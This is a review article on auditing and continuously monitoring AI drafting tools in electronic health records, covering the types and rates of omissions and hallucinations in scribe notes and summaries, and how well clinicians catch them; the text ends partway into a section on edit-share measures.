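# Auditing and continuous monitoring of AI drafting tools in electronic health records

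## What are AI drafting tools, and where can a draft go wrong?

An electronic health record is the digital file in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. Writing in it takes up a large share of clinicians' working time, and many hospitals and clinics now use software that does part of the writing. An AI drafting tool writes a clinical document for a clinician to review, edit and sign or send. It uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting likely next words. Auditing and monitoring such a tool means finding out how often its drafts are wrong once clinicians are using it for real patients, and whether that rate is changing.

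Clinicians are supposed to catch the errors when they review a draft. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) compared 74 official documents from regulators, government bodies and health systems, and found that they repeatedly treat AI-written text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the same documents say far less about the time and support clinicians need to review the text properly.

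### Four kinds of tool

An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician signs. The draft's source, meaning the material it is made from, is the recording and its transcript. Some products also turn the transcript into referral letters, letters to the patient and clinical codes, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

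Reply-drafting tools draft answers to messages that patients send through the clinic's website or app. On its *AI for Clinicians* page, Epic, the largest US supplier of health record software, gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, where the tool drafts answers for nurses. The reply goes to the patient, who may not be able to tell if something is missing.

A chart summary condenses earlier notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient. It is an aid to reading, so often nobody signs it. It may cover only part of the chart. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a randomised trial of Epic's tool among 284 outpatient physicians. According to a copy of the trial record on the website Syfrah, the tool picks recent notes, or lets the clinician pick them, up to a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. If a patient has a long history, an important fact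 from years ago may never reach the model.

The last kind of tool uses the notes from a hospital stay to draft the discharge summary, which tells the next clinician what happened during the stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York in which residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the AI's account of the hospital course and senior physicians then reviewed it. Stanford (2026) reported on a similar tool whose drafts doctors were free to ignore. The doctors adopted it quickly, which surprised the researchers.

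The table gives the share of physicians who reported using each kind in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), with the 2024 share in brackets.

| Tool | Source | Who signs or sends | Physicians using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Recording and transcript of the visit | The clinician who saw the patient signs | 28% (21%) |
| Reply to a patient message | The patient's message | A clinician or nurse sends | 19% (9%) |
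| Chart summary | Earlier notes | Often nobody; the clinician reads it | 28% (12%) |
| Discharge summary | Notes from the hospital stay | A hospital doctor signs | 30% (20%) |

These categories fit only loosely because the survey grouped visit notes with billing codes and medical charts, and discharge instructions with care plans and progress notes. The first and last rows therefore probably overstate the use of the tools they name. Figures for hospitals are higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic's system had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025, though it counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. An Epic spokesperson quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) said the company's patient summaries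 were used more than 16 million times a month.

### One visit, from speech to record

Suppose Anna Reed, aged 61, sees her family doctor about a painful knee and brings her sister. Reed takes pantoprazole for heartburn and mentions that aspirin once made her throat swell. Her sister says that she herself has had a stomach ulcer. The doctor presses the knee and notices that it is warm and swollen, but says only "okay". The doctor then suggests naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, remembers the aspirin reaction, withdraws the suggestion and recommends paracetamol.

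Information can first be lost when the visit is recorded. If nobody describes a swollen knee aloud, no later stage can recover that finding. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how scribes work, also lists gestures, side conversations, and the doctor's unspoken reasoning as information lost this way. This happens in everyday practice. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, doctors had to add examination findings by hand because they had not spoken them in enough detail.

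Speech recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript, choosing the words that best fit the audio and the patterns in its training data. It is more likely to get unusual drug names wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that at a cardiology clinic working in Dutch, *pantoprazole* was transcribed as *plantenzorg*, "plant care". The noise of a scraping chair could also make the software miss Reed's remark about aspirin. The word error rate, the usual score for transcripts, would barely change, since it gives every wrong word the same weight. *Beyond WER* (2026) criticises the score for this, because dropping a clinical detail can be catastrophic while dropping a filler word is harmless.

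The software also has to work out who said what. If it attributes the sister's words to Reed, the note wrongly records that Reed has an ulcer. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a subtler error, in which the transcript attributes a patient's description of a symptom to the clinician, so the complaint becomes a clinical finding. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed feedback from people using scribes in ordinary practice and found reports of similar mix-ups, including confusion between the histories of patients and their caregivers.

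Many transcript errors never reach the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and traced the errors of the four that produced a transcript. On average, 19.5% of those errors reached the note. The language model may correct some of the rest from context. But even when the transcript is accurate, the next stage can introduce errors into the note.

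At that stage the model selects, condenses and rearranges. It can drop Reed's allergy, even though it was transcribed correctly, because she mentioned it in passing. Two of the five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The model can also add things that nobody said. If the clinician doesn't say any findings aloud, it may supply a normal knee examination, since notes about knees usually contain one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in notes of telephone consultations, which presented the patient's history as a physical examination that could not have taken place. In one consultation, two products also recorded a treatment as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. In Reed's case, that error would put naproxen in the plan. A single consultation shows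 that the error occurs, but not how often.

Next the doctor reviews the draft, either right away or after seeing several more patients. Some hospitals add a check before this step. At Saint Luke's in Kansas City, a second AI agent checks the summary, according to KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals*. The doctor may strike out the naproxen and the ulcer, but may also miss them, as clinicians in experiments often do, or delete a correct sentence while shortening a wordy draft. If the scribe has no direct link to the record, someone has to copy the text across and may lose a paragraph or paste the text into the wrong patient's file.

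Once the doctor signs the draft, it becomes the note, and the doctor is responsible for its content. Other software then starts to use it. Eight months later, Reed arrives at an emergency department with back pain, and the doctor there opens an AI-generated chart summary. The summary matches the knee note, but the note doesn't mention Reed's allergy, so the summary doesn't either, and the doctor prescribes an anti-inflammatory. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that errors can spread in the same way to risk prediction models and quality dashboards that take their data from notes.

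### What counts as an error

Four terms are enough to sort most of what went wrong in Reed's visit.

- An omission is clinically important information that the source contains and the draft leaves out. Example: Reed describes her reaction to aspirin on the recording, and the note does not mention it.
- A hallucination is a statement in the draft that the source does not support. Example: the note calls Reed a smoker, though nobody discussed smoking.
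- A commission error is any error of added or altered content, hallucinations included. Example: the patient reports an allergy to prawns and the draft reads "nil known", a case from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*.
- Severity is how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, graded on a written scale. Example: a missing throat-swelling reaction grades high, and a wrong date for an old ankle sprain grades low.

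Anderson and colleagues had two clinicians grade each error on a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A score of 2 or more meant potential for moderate to severe harm, and a 4 meant a risk of death. Only one error received a 4. It occurred in a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, in which the clinician had planned immediate admission and intravenous antibiotics. In the draft, the clinician was considering admission and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

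These terms overlap more than the list suggests. The prawn allergy counts as a commission error because the draft contains a false statement, but the next reader misses the same fact as if the line were blank. Researchers also classify errors differently. Anderson and colleagues had a third class for "partially correct" items, while *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* separated inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations. Two published omission rates may therefore differ only because the researchers classified the same errors differently.

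A bigger difficulty is that whether something counts as an omission depends on the source the draft is compared with. Reed's swollen knee is clinically important and missing from the note, but it was never on the recording, so by the definition above it is not an omission. If the chair drowned out the allergy, an auditor who listens carefully to the recording may still find an omission, but an auditor who has only the transcript will find none. The emergency department's chart summary is complete compared with the notes but dangerously incomplete compared with what Reed once told her doctor. Anyone who reports an omission rate has to specify which source they used.

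### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than false statements. A doctor who reads in the draft that Reed has had an ulcer can compare that with memory and strike it out. To notice a missing allergy, the doctor has to recall the conversation independently of the draft, judge which parts of it belonged in a note, and then check that each is there. Anderson and colleagues observe that correcting an omission takes both recognition and recall. A fluent draft makes omissions even harder to notice, since it reads like a finished note.

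Omissions are also harder for software to check than unsupported claims. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that software can check each claim in a summary against the record, but has no fixed set of claims to verify when looking for omissions. Someone or something must first decide which facts in the record matter.

Clinicians who use an AI scribe were in the room, so they can check the draft against their memory of the visit. Clinicians who read a chart summary may have no such memory. The emergency doctor had never met Reed and opened the summary to avoid reading the whole chart, but could find what it left out only by reading the chart.

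### Testing, auditing and monitoring

The purpose of testing before launch is to decide whether a tool is good enough to start using. For example, in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) ran six scribes on audio from four simulated visits, added background noise and interruptions, and compared the notes with ones physicians had written. None of the six was consistently free of errors. In a simulation, testers know exactly what a good note should contain, but there are few patients and they follow a script.

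A one-time audit takes a sample of drafts from a tool already in service and counts the faults. It can use real consultations, with their digressions and accents, but the result describes only one period and one version of the software. Continuous monitoring repeats the count on fresh samples, by the same method, while the tool is in use, so a rise in the fault rate becomes visible. NHS England asks hospitals to carry out ongoing audits of clinical documentation, review incident reports, and collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Incident reports alone would be a weak substitute for audits because they miss errors that nobody notices. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, a report by England's safety investigator, HSSIB, also describes signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature.

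Monitoring matters partly because a tool's performance can change after it is tested. This change, called drift, has several causes, the most obvious being suppliers' updates. Testers in the south-west of England, whose report Atiku cites, found suppliers' accuracy "not consistent over time" because the suppliers regularly update the underlying algorithms. Anderson and colleagues tested the versions current between December 2024 and February 2025. A hospital using one of those products in December 2026 may well be running different software under the same name.

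Hospitals also change the tools by writing prompts, the instructions for what sort of document the model should produce. Asking for shorter notes could mean that fewer facts are included. At Rome Health in upstate New York, the chief medical information officer writes some of the prompts for physicians and builds templates for them, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*. The system's previous scribe offered only simple options, such as paragraphs or bullet points. The newer one accepts any instructions users give, so two clinics in one hospital can in effect be using different tools.

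The error rate can change when the work changes, even if the software and prompts stay the same. A scribe that did well in family medicine may be used in neurology for the first time when the hospital extends its licence, and there is little evidence on how well it will perform there. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, which tested two scribes in cardiology, gastroenterology, haematology-oncology and neurology, noted that thorough comparisons between specialties were largely absent. Clinicians who adopt the tool later may speak their findings aloud less often than the enthusiasts who joined the pilot. In the general practice study, summaries were worse for patients who switched between languages during the consultation, so draft quality could fall at a clinic that begins to serve more such patients.

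## How often do drafts omit or misstate things?

In the audits that counted faulty documents, roughly 15% to 50% of drafts left out something important. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tools, but much of it may come from how the auditors counted. Published hallucination rates vary even more. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. To judge whether its own rate is high, a hospital first needs to know what each published rate measures.

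### Visit notes

The best evidence from real visits comes from UC Davis Health in California, where 31 volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the physicians rated 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning things that somebody said but that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. Some drafts had more than one kind of fault, and 68% had no reported fault.

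The physicians also graded the severity of each error from 0 to 5. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5, which meant a serious or imminent risk. Seven drafts had an omission that severe, including one that didn't mention a CT scan the clinician had discussed.

If those 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error of that severity. They may not have been, since the physicians were early adopters and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. The physicians also relied on memory, usually about four hours after the visit, so they could not report a fact they had forgotten, which would make 18% too low. But the survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included when writing without AI, so some of the omissions may be matters of personal style.

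In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) found errors in far more drafts, 31 of 44 (70%). They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a researcher and a medical resident read aloud twice to each of two commercial scribes. The residents found 127 errors in the resulting drafts, or 2.9 per draft. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

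A resident who has just read a script aloud is better placed to notice a gap than a doctor at the end of a clinic. The residents also did not grade severity, so the 127 errors include minor ones, such as an ear examination that didn't specify which ear. The 70% is therefore comparable with the 32% of UC Davis drafts that had any fault, not the 5.3% that had a serious one.

Fox and colleagues used AI models to review 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from 142 recorded or invented consultations. One model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines.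 In one note, "up to two" 500 mg paracetamol tablets became a single tablet, which halved the maximum dose.

The scribes in this test had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes made up a name, a sex or a date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding findings of this kind, the rate falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians checked small samples of findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12. But both also judged that all 13 of the rejected findings they saw were real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which from this test.

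### Summaries of charts and hospital stays

In a widely cited study at UC San Diego Health, ten physicians tried Epic's chart summary tool on recent patient records in a test environment. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarised notes.

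The figure of 46 out of 147 (31%) is not an omission rate, because the physicians' comments were voluntary and nobody systematically compared every summary with the chart. The tool also used an old model, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. Its limit of 8,192 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) covered both the notes and the summary. The physicians made 27 further comments about this and similar technical limits, including a complaint that the tool had room for only two notes.

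In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the emergency physician's note for 100 randomly chosen visits, and two residents in emergency medicine compared each summary with the note. The residents found omissions in 47% of the summaries and hallucinations in 42%, while 33% had no errors. An older model, GPT-3.5, did worse, with omissions in 50% and hallucinations in 64%.

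The hallucination figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use. The study used notes with identifying details blacked out, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled in the blanks. A hospital's own notes would not have these gaps. One of the 15 was the most dangerous error in the study, in which the model wrote that a patient with migraine had vertigo that was probably caused by a stroke. The blacked-out details are less likely to explain the omissions. Most omissions were minor, and the average error of any type scored 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7. But two omissions scored 4, which meant potential for permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the stroke team, and the other left out a measurement of eye pressure.

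For summaries of a whole hospital stay, the rate depends a great deal on how thoroughly reviewers check. TechTarget reported on a ten-week trial in which a tool wrote 1,274 daily summaries and physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of them. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. Lin and colleagues used software to help reviewers find omissions. For each of 25 hospital stays, it picked out up to ten sentences from the notes that an AI summary seemed to have missed, and two clinicians judged each one. On average, 5.6 omissions per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician. This help probably explains part of the difference between the two results, but the summaries also came from different models.

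In August 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York posted a preprint evaluating a newer Epic tool. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an article on a health technology website, they built an automated detector that split each summary into single claims and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, an average of about seven out of 60 claims per summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims in a test that covered only 295 claims from five summaries.

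The evaluation gives no omission rate because its detector checked only for hallucinations. But the tool could have missed a lot, since its summaries drew on an average of just 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and a few recent ones can contain much of what is in the rest, so Yesil Science may be too harsh in calling this "cherry-picking". The researchers also generated 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. An auditor who generates a new summary may be checking a different text from the one the clinician read.

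### Replies to patients

The largest dataset on replies to patients comes from Dartmouth. The university's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, but that is the size of the whole collection. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) set aside 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

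One study compared each draft with a reply written by a clinician. On two of the test sets, drafts from three small models without special training contained 26% and 31% of what the clinicians had written. Only 7% and 12% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. Taken literally, these figures mean that turning a draft into the clinician's reply would require adding about 70% of the reply and deleting about 90% of the draft.

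These figures are not error rates, because two good clinicians can answer the same message differently and the method would count every difference against the draft. The models did better when the researchers compared only broad themes, such as reassurance or planning a test. They were notably poor at asking the patient questions. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for some changes in diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Her message didn't mention pregnancy, so the missing question isn't strictly an omission, and a hospital that counts only facts missing from the draft would record no fault. An audit of replies therefore needs a separate category for questions that the draft should have asked.

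### Turning a rate per sentence into a rate per note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest rates in this literature, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe. They tried 18 versions of their prompts and software on the transcripts of 25 mock consultations, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

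The two percentages have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts, which contain almost four times as many. So although the omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, the doctors found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

The share of notes with at least one error can be estimated from the error rate per sentence, *p*, and the average number of sentences per note or transcript, *n*. If errors occur independently, the chance that all *n* sentences are error-free is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the estimated share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

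| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Rate per sentence (*p*) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average sentences checked per note (*n*) | 28.9 | 110.2 |
| Average faulty sentences per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Notes with at least one, if independent | 35% | 98% |
| Notes with at least one major error, if independent | 17% | 47% |

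The last two rows rest on three assumptions that aren't quite true: every sentence is equally likely to be faulty, an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in the next more likely, and all notes and transcripts are of average length. Errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, which leaves more notes with no errors. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, drafts averaged 2.9 errors each. If those errors had fallen independently, about 94% of drafts would have had at least one, but only 70% did. So 35% and 98% are probably too high. The averages of 0.42 and 3.8 faulty sentences per note don't depend on these assumptions.

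Some of the 18 versions were much worse than others, so these averages don't describe any one product. A version that extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. A version with a better prompt produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes.

Melinda McGuire, a health records specialist quoted in Goar's *CDI's Battle Against AI Hallucinations, Context Errors*, says that hospital executives often take a supplier's claim of "98% accuracy" to mean that 98% of finished notes are free of errors. If the figure refers to sentences instead, and errors occur independently, about 44% of 29-sentence notes would contain at least one error.

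### Why the counts still disagree

Even counts per document differ widely, as the next table shows.

| Audit | Drafts | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | The physician who saw the patient | 18% with an omission, 11.5% with a hallucination |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes from re-enacted visits | The resident who read the script | 70% with any error |
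| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from recorded or invented visits | AI models told to refute each error | 31.3% with any error, 15.4% with an omission |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 GPT-4 emergency summaries | Two residents | 47% with an omission, 42% with a hallucination |
| TechTarget | 100 hospital-stay summaries | Physicians in the trial | 25% with an omission, 2% with a hallucination |

The reviewer's strictness may affect the measured error rate more than anything else. Fox and colleagues tested this on 1,295 possible errors in 115 of their notes, changing only the instruction and keeping the model and evidence the same. The model accepted 9.3% of the errors when told to refute any it defensibly could, and 79% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 28% to 97%. Changing the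 model had a smaller but still large effect. Under the instruction to refute, a model from another company found errors in 55% of the same notes, compared with 28% for the first model.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So it would be a mistake to treat either 28% or 97% as the true rate. A hospital can choose a stricter or looser standard as long as it writes the standard down and keeps to it.

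The definition of an omission can also change the count. Suppose Reed's note leaves the allergy list blank but mentions her aspirin reaction in the plan, as the reason for recommending paracetamol. Some researchers would count an omission because the fact is missing from where the next doctor will look. Fox and colleagues would not, because their models accept a mention anywhere in the note. They examined 40 omissions that the models had rejected, 10 of them for this reason.

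The models also accepted only 6.1% of possible omissions, against 24.6% of possible fabrications, probably because deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. Developers face the same difficulty. The team behind NYU Langone's discharge summaries told Becker's Hospital Review that they had found no consensus in the literature on what makes a good hospital-course summary.

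This helps to explain why estimates of how common omissions are seem to conflict. Omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors in the earlier scribe audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, including the one by Anderson and colleagues, but only 23% in Fox and colleagues' own audit. These shares depend on how many other errors the reviewers accepted. Fox and colleagues also found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. Both figures measure the share of notes with omissions, but the methods were so different that the match could be luck.

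The measured error rate also depends on the choice of consultations. In the same census, using the same method, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% for one set of invented scenarios to 43.4% for recordings of British doctors with actors as patients. An audit of real visits against their recordings would combine the realism of the UC Davis pilot with the complete source material of a simulation, but the hospital would have to keep the recordings.

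Who wrote the study also matters. University or hospital staff wrote the audits by Taylor, Biro, Kahl, Williams, Seegmiller and their colleagues. The three-product census lists its lead author's address at a company called Composo, but it tests none of its authors' own products. Suppliers' staff wrote the study by Asgari and colleagues and several others that the census cites. In one of these, the rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors. Another supplier advertised that its product captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical.

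### Are notes written by clinicians any better?

Clinicians also leave things out and get things wrong, so a 30% error rate in AI drafts is best judged against theirs. The largest direct comparison so far favours humans. Reddy and colleagues (2026), whose study Fox and colleagues summarise, put five standard primary care cases through 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. In a supplier's own study, by Palm and colleagues (2025), reviewers also rated the AI worse, reporting hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The reviewers probably applied the term very broadly, since it is hard to believe that physicians invent something in a fifth of their notes.

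A small trial in an outpatient clinic had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by a scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The scribe scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5), which includes freedom from omissions, and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). This pattern is plausible because a scribe can record everything people say, while a busy clinician writes a short note.

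Both this trial and the one by Reddy and colleagues used versions of a quality scale that proved unreliable in an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes, also cited in the census. In that study, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of just 0.07. A large panel of raters can average out some of that noise, but 18 pairs of notes are too few to do so.

Human-written notes look less accurate when their errors are counted against a transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. Their standard was stricter than clinical practice requires, since a good short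 note can leave out much of what people said. If a hospital applied that standard only to its AI scribe, the scribe would look very inaccurate, even if clinicians' notes had just as many discrepancies.

Asgari and colleagues argue that careful prompting brought major errors in their AI-drafted notes below the rates reported for humans. They cite earlier work that found an average of at least one error and four omissions in clinicians' notes. Different reviewers counted the AI and human errors under different rules, so the comparison is weak, and the census includes no human notes. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe has made its records better or worse would have to audit a sample of its clinicians' own notes by the same method, preferably before most of them start using the tool.

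## Do clinicians catch the errors, and do their edits reveal them?

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct a draft before it enters the record or goes to a patient, but in two experiments clinicians missed between half and three quarters of the omissions. Having software count the corrections is an easy way to monitor a tool, but it works only if clinicians catch most errors, because an error that nobody corrects leaves no edit to count.

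### A test with planted errors

The most direct test of clinician review so far is a simulation led by Biro, who also led the study of re-enacted visits. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

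Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One did not reflect the urgency of a patient's signs of a possible blood clot. The other offered general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. These two are omissions in a slightly broader sense than the one used so far, because the replies left out warnings that the signs in the messages called for.

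According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Fifteen missed the omission in the reply about the child, the most for any error. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

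For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Of the 11 to 13 who edited it, only five to seven fixed the error, and the rest changed something else.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted them and 15 considered them safe to use. Since 19 of the physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one.

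Twenty physicians and four errors are too few for precise estimates. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. So the study can't show whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements, although Fox and colleagues note that its physicians caught both at about the same rate. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. Because every physician worked from drafts, the results also don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

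### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and check it too little. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) explain in *From authoring to editing* why drafting tools encourage it. A clinician writing a note has to decide what matters, put it in order and justify the plan. Reading a fluent draft takes much less effort, and the clinician can easily accept it without repeating that work.

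The draft can also influence the physician's judgement. Medical Economics lists two related explanations for the simulation's results: physicians may assume that a draft agrees with what they already think, or may stop considering other diagnoses once the draft offers a plausible one. For example, a physician who reads a draft about stomach viruses before thinking about the child's symptoms may see only symptoms of a stomach virus.

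Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention also slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, physicians will review drafts less carefully as the tools improve. Suppose a software update cuts the share of drafts with an important omission from 20% to 10%, but physicians relax and catch only a quarter of these omissions instead of half. The share of signed notes with such an omission then falls only from 10% to 7.5%.

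Omissions in visit notes are hard to catch partly because the doctor has to remember the conversation. The simulation suggests that memory isn't the only obstacle, since the physicians had both the patient's message and the draft. To catch the missing warning, they had to work out for themselves what a good reply would contain, which is work the draft was supposed to save them.

### Would time, training and access to the source help?

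In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians extra time, the source text and clear instructions to highlight important content missing from AI summaries of visit transcripts and hospital notes. Across 75 reviews, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without further help.

This detection rate is higher than the quarter to a third in Biro's simulation, but the clinicians took an average of 11.4 minutes per summary. At that pace, reviewing 20 notes a day would take a doctor almost four hours. In about half of the reviews, software also flagged sentences that the summary seemed to have missed. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3% in those reviews, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The rate was 79.0% when omissions pointed out by either the clinician or the software were counted, and the reviews took no longer than those without the software.

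Some of the omissions the clinicians appeared to miss may be differences of opinion. An AI model had labelled which sentences were important omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. When two clinicians independently labelled a sample, they didn't fully agree with each other either, especially on short visit notes. Fox and colleagues cite rates ranging from 42% to 92% for radiologists looking for omissions in a different, easier task.

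Older evidence suggests that review can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mostly produces wrong words, which readers can often spot because they make no sense. It is harder to notice that a well-written note has left out an allergy, because the text still makes sense without it.

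Links to the source have a similar limitation. After a study of AI-written hospital summaries at NYU Langone, the hospital and Epic added citations that link statements in the draft to the notes they came from. This should make hallucinations faster to check, but it doesn't help a doctor find a fact that the draft leaves out, which may be in a note that isn't cited.

Training clinicians to catch errors in AI drafts is mostly untested. Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether doctors in training catch the errors in AI-written notes. They also found no teaching on how to use ambient scribes in the public materials of 25 leading US medical schools. They propose exercises in which students correct notes with planted errors, estimate how many they caught and then see the real number. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this works.

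### The share of text edited

A hospital that can't assume its clinicians catch most errors might still learn something from their edits. The easiest measure to collect is the share of the draft that clinicians change before signing, but developers and researchers calculate it in different ways.

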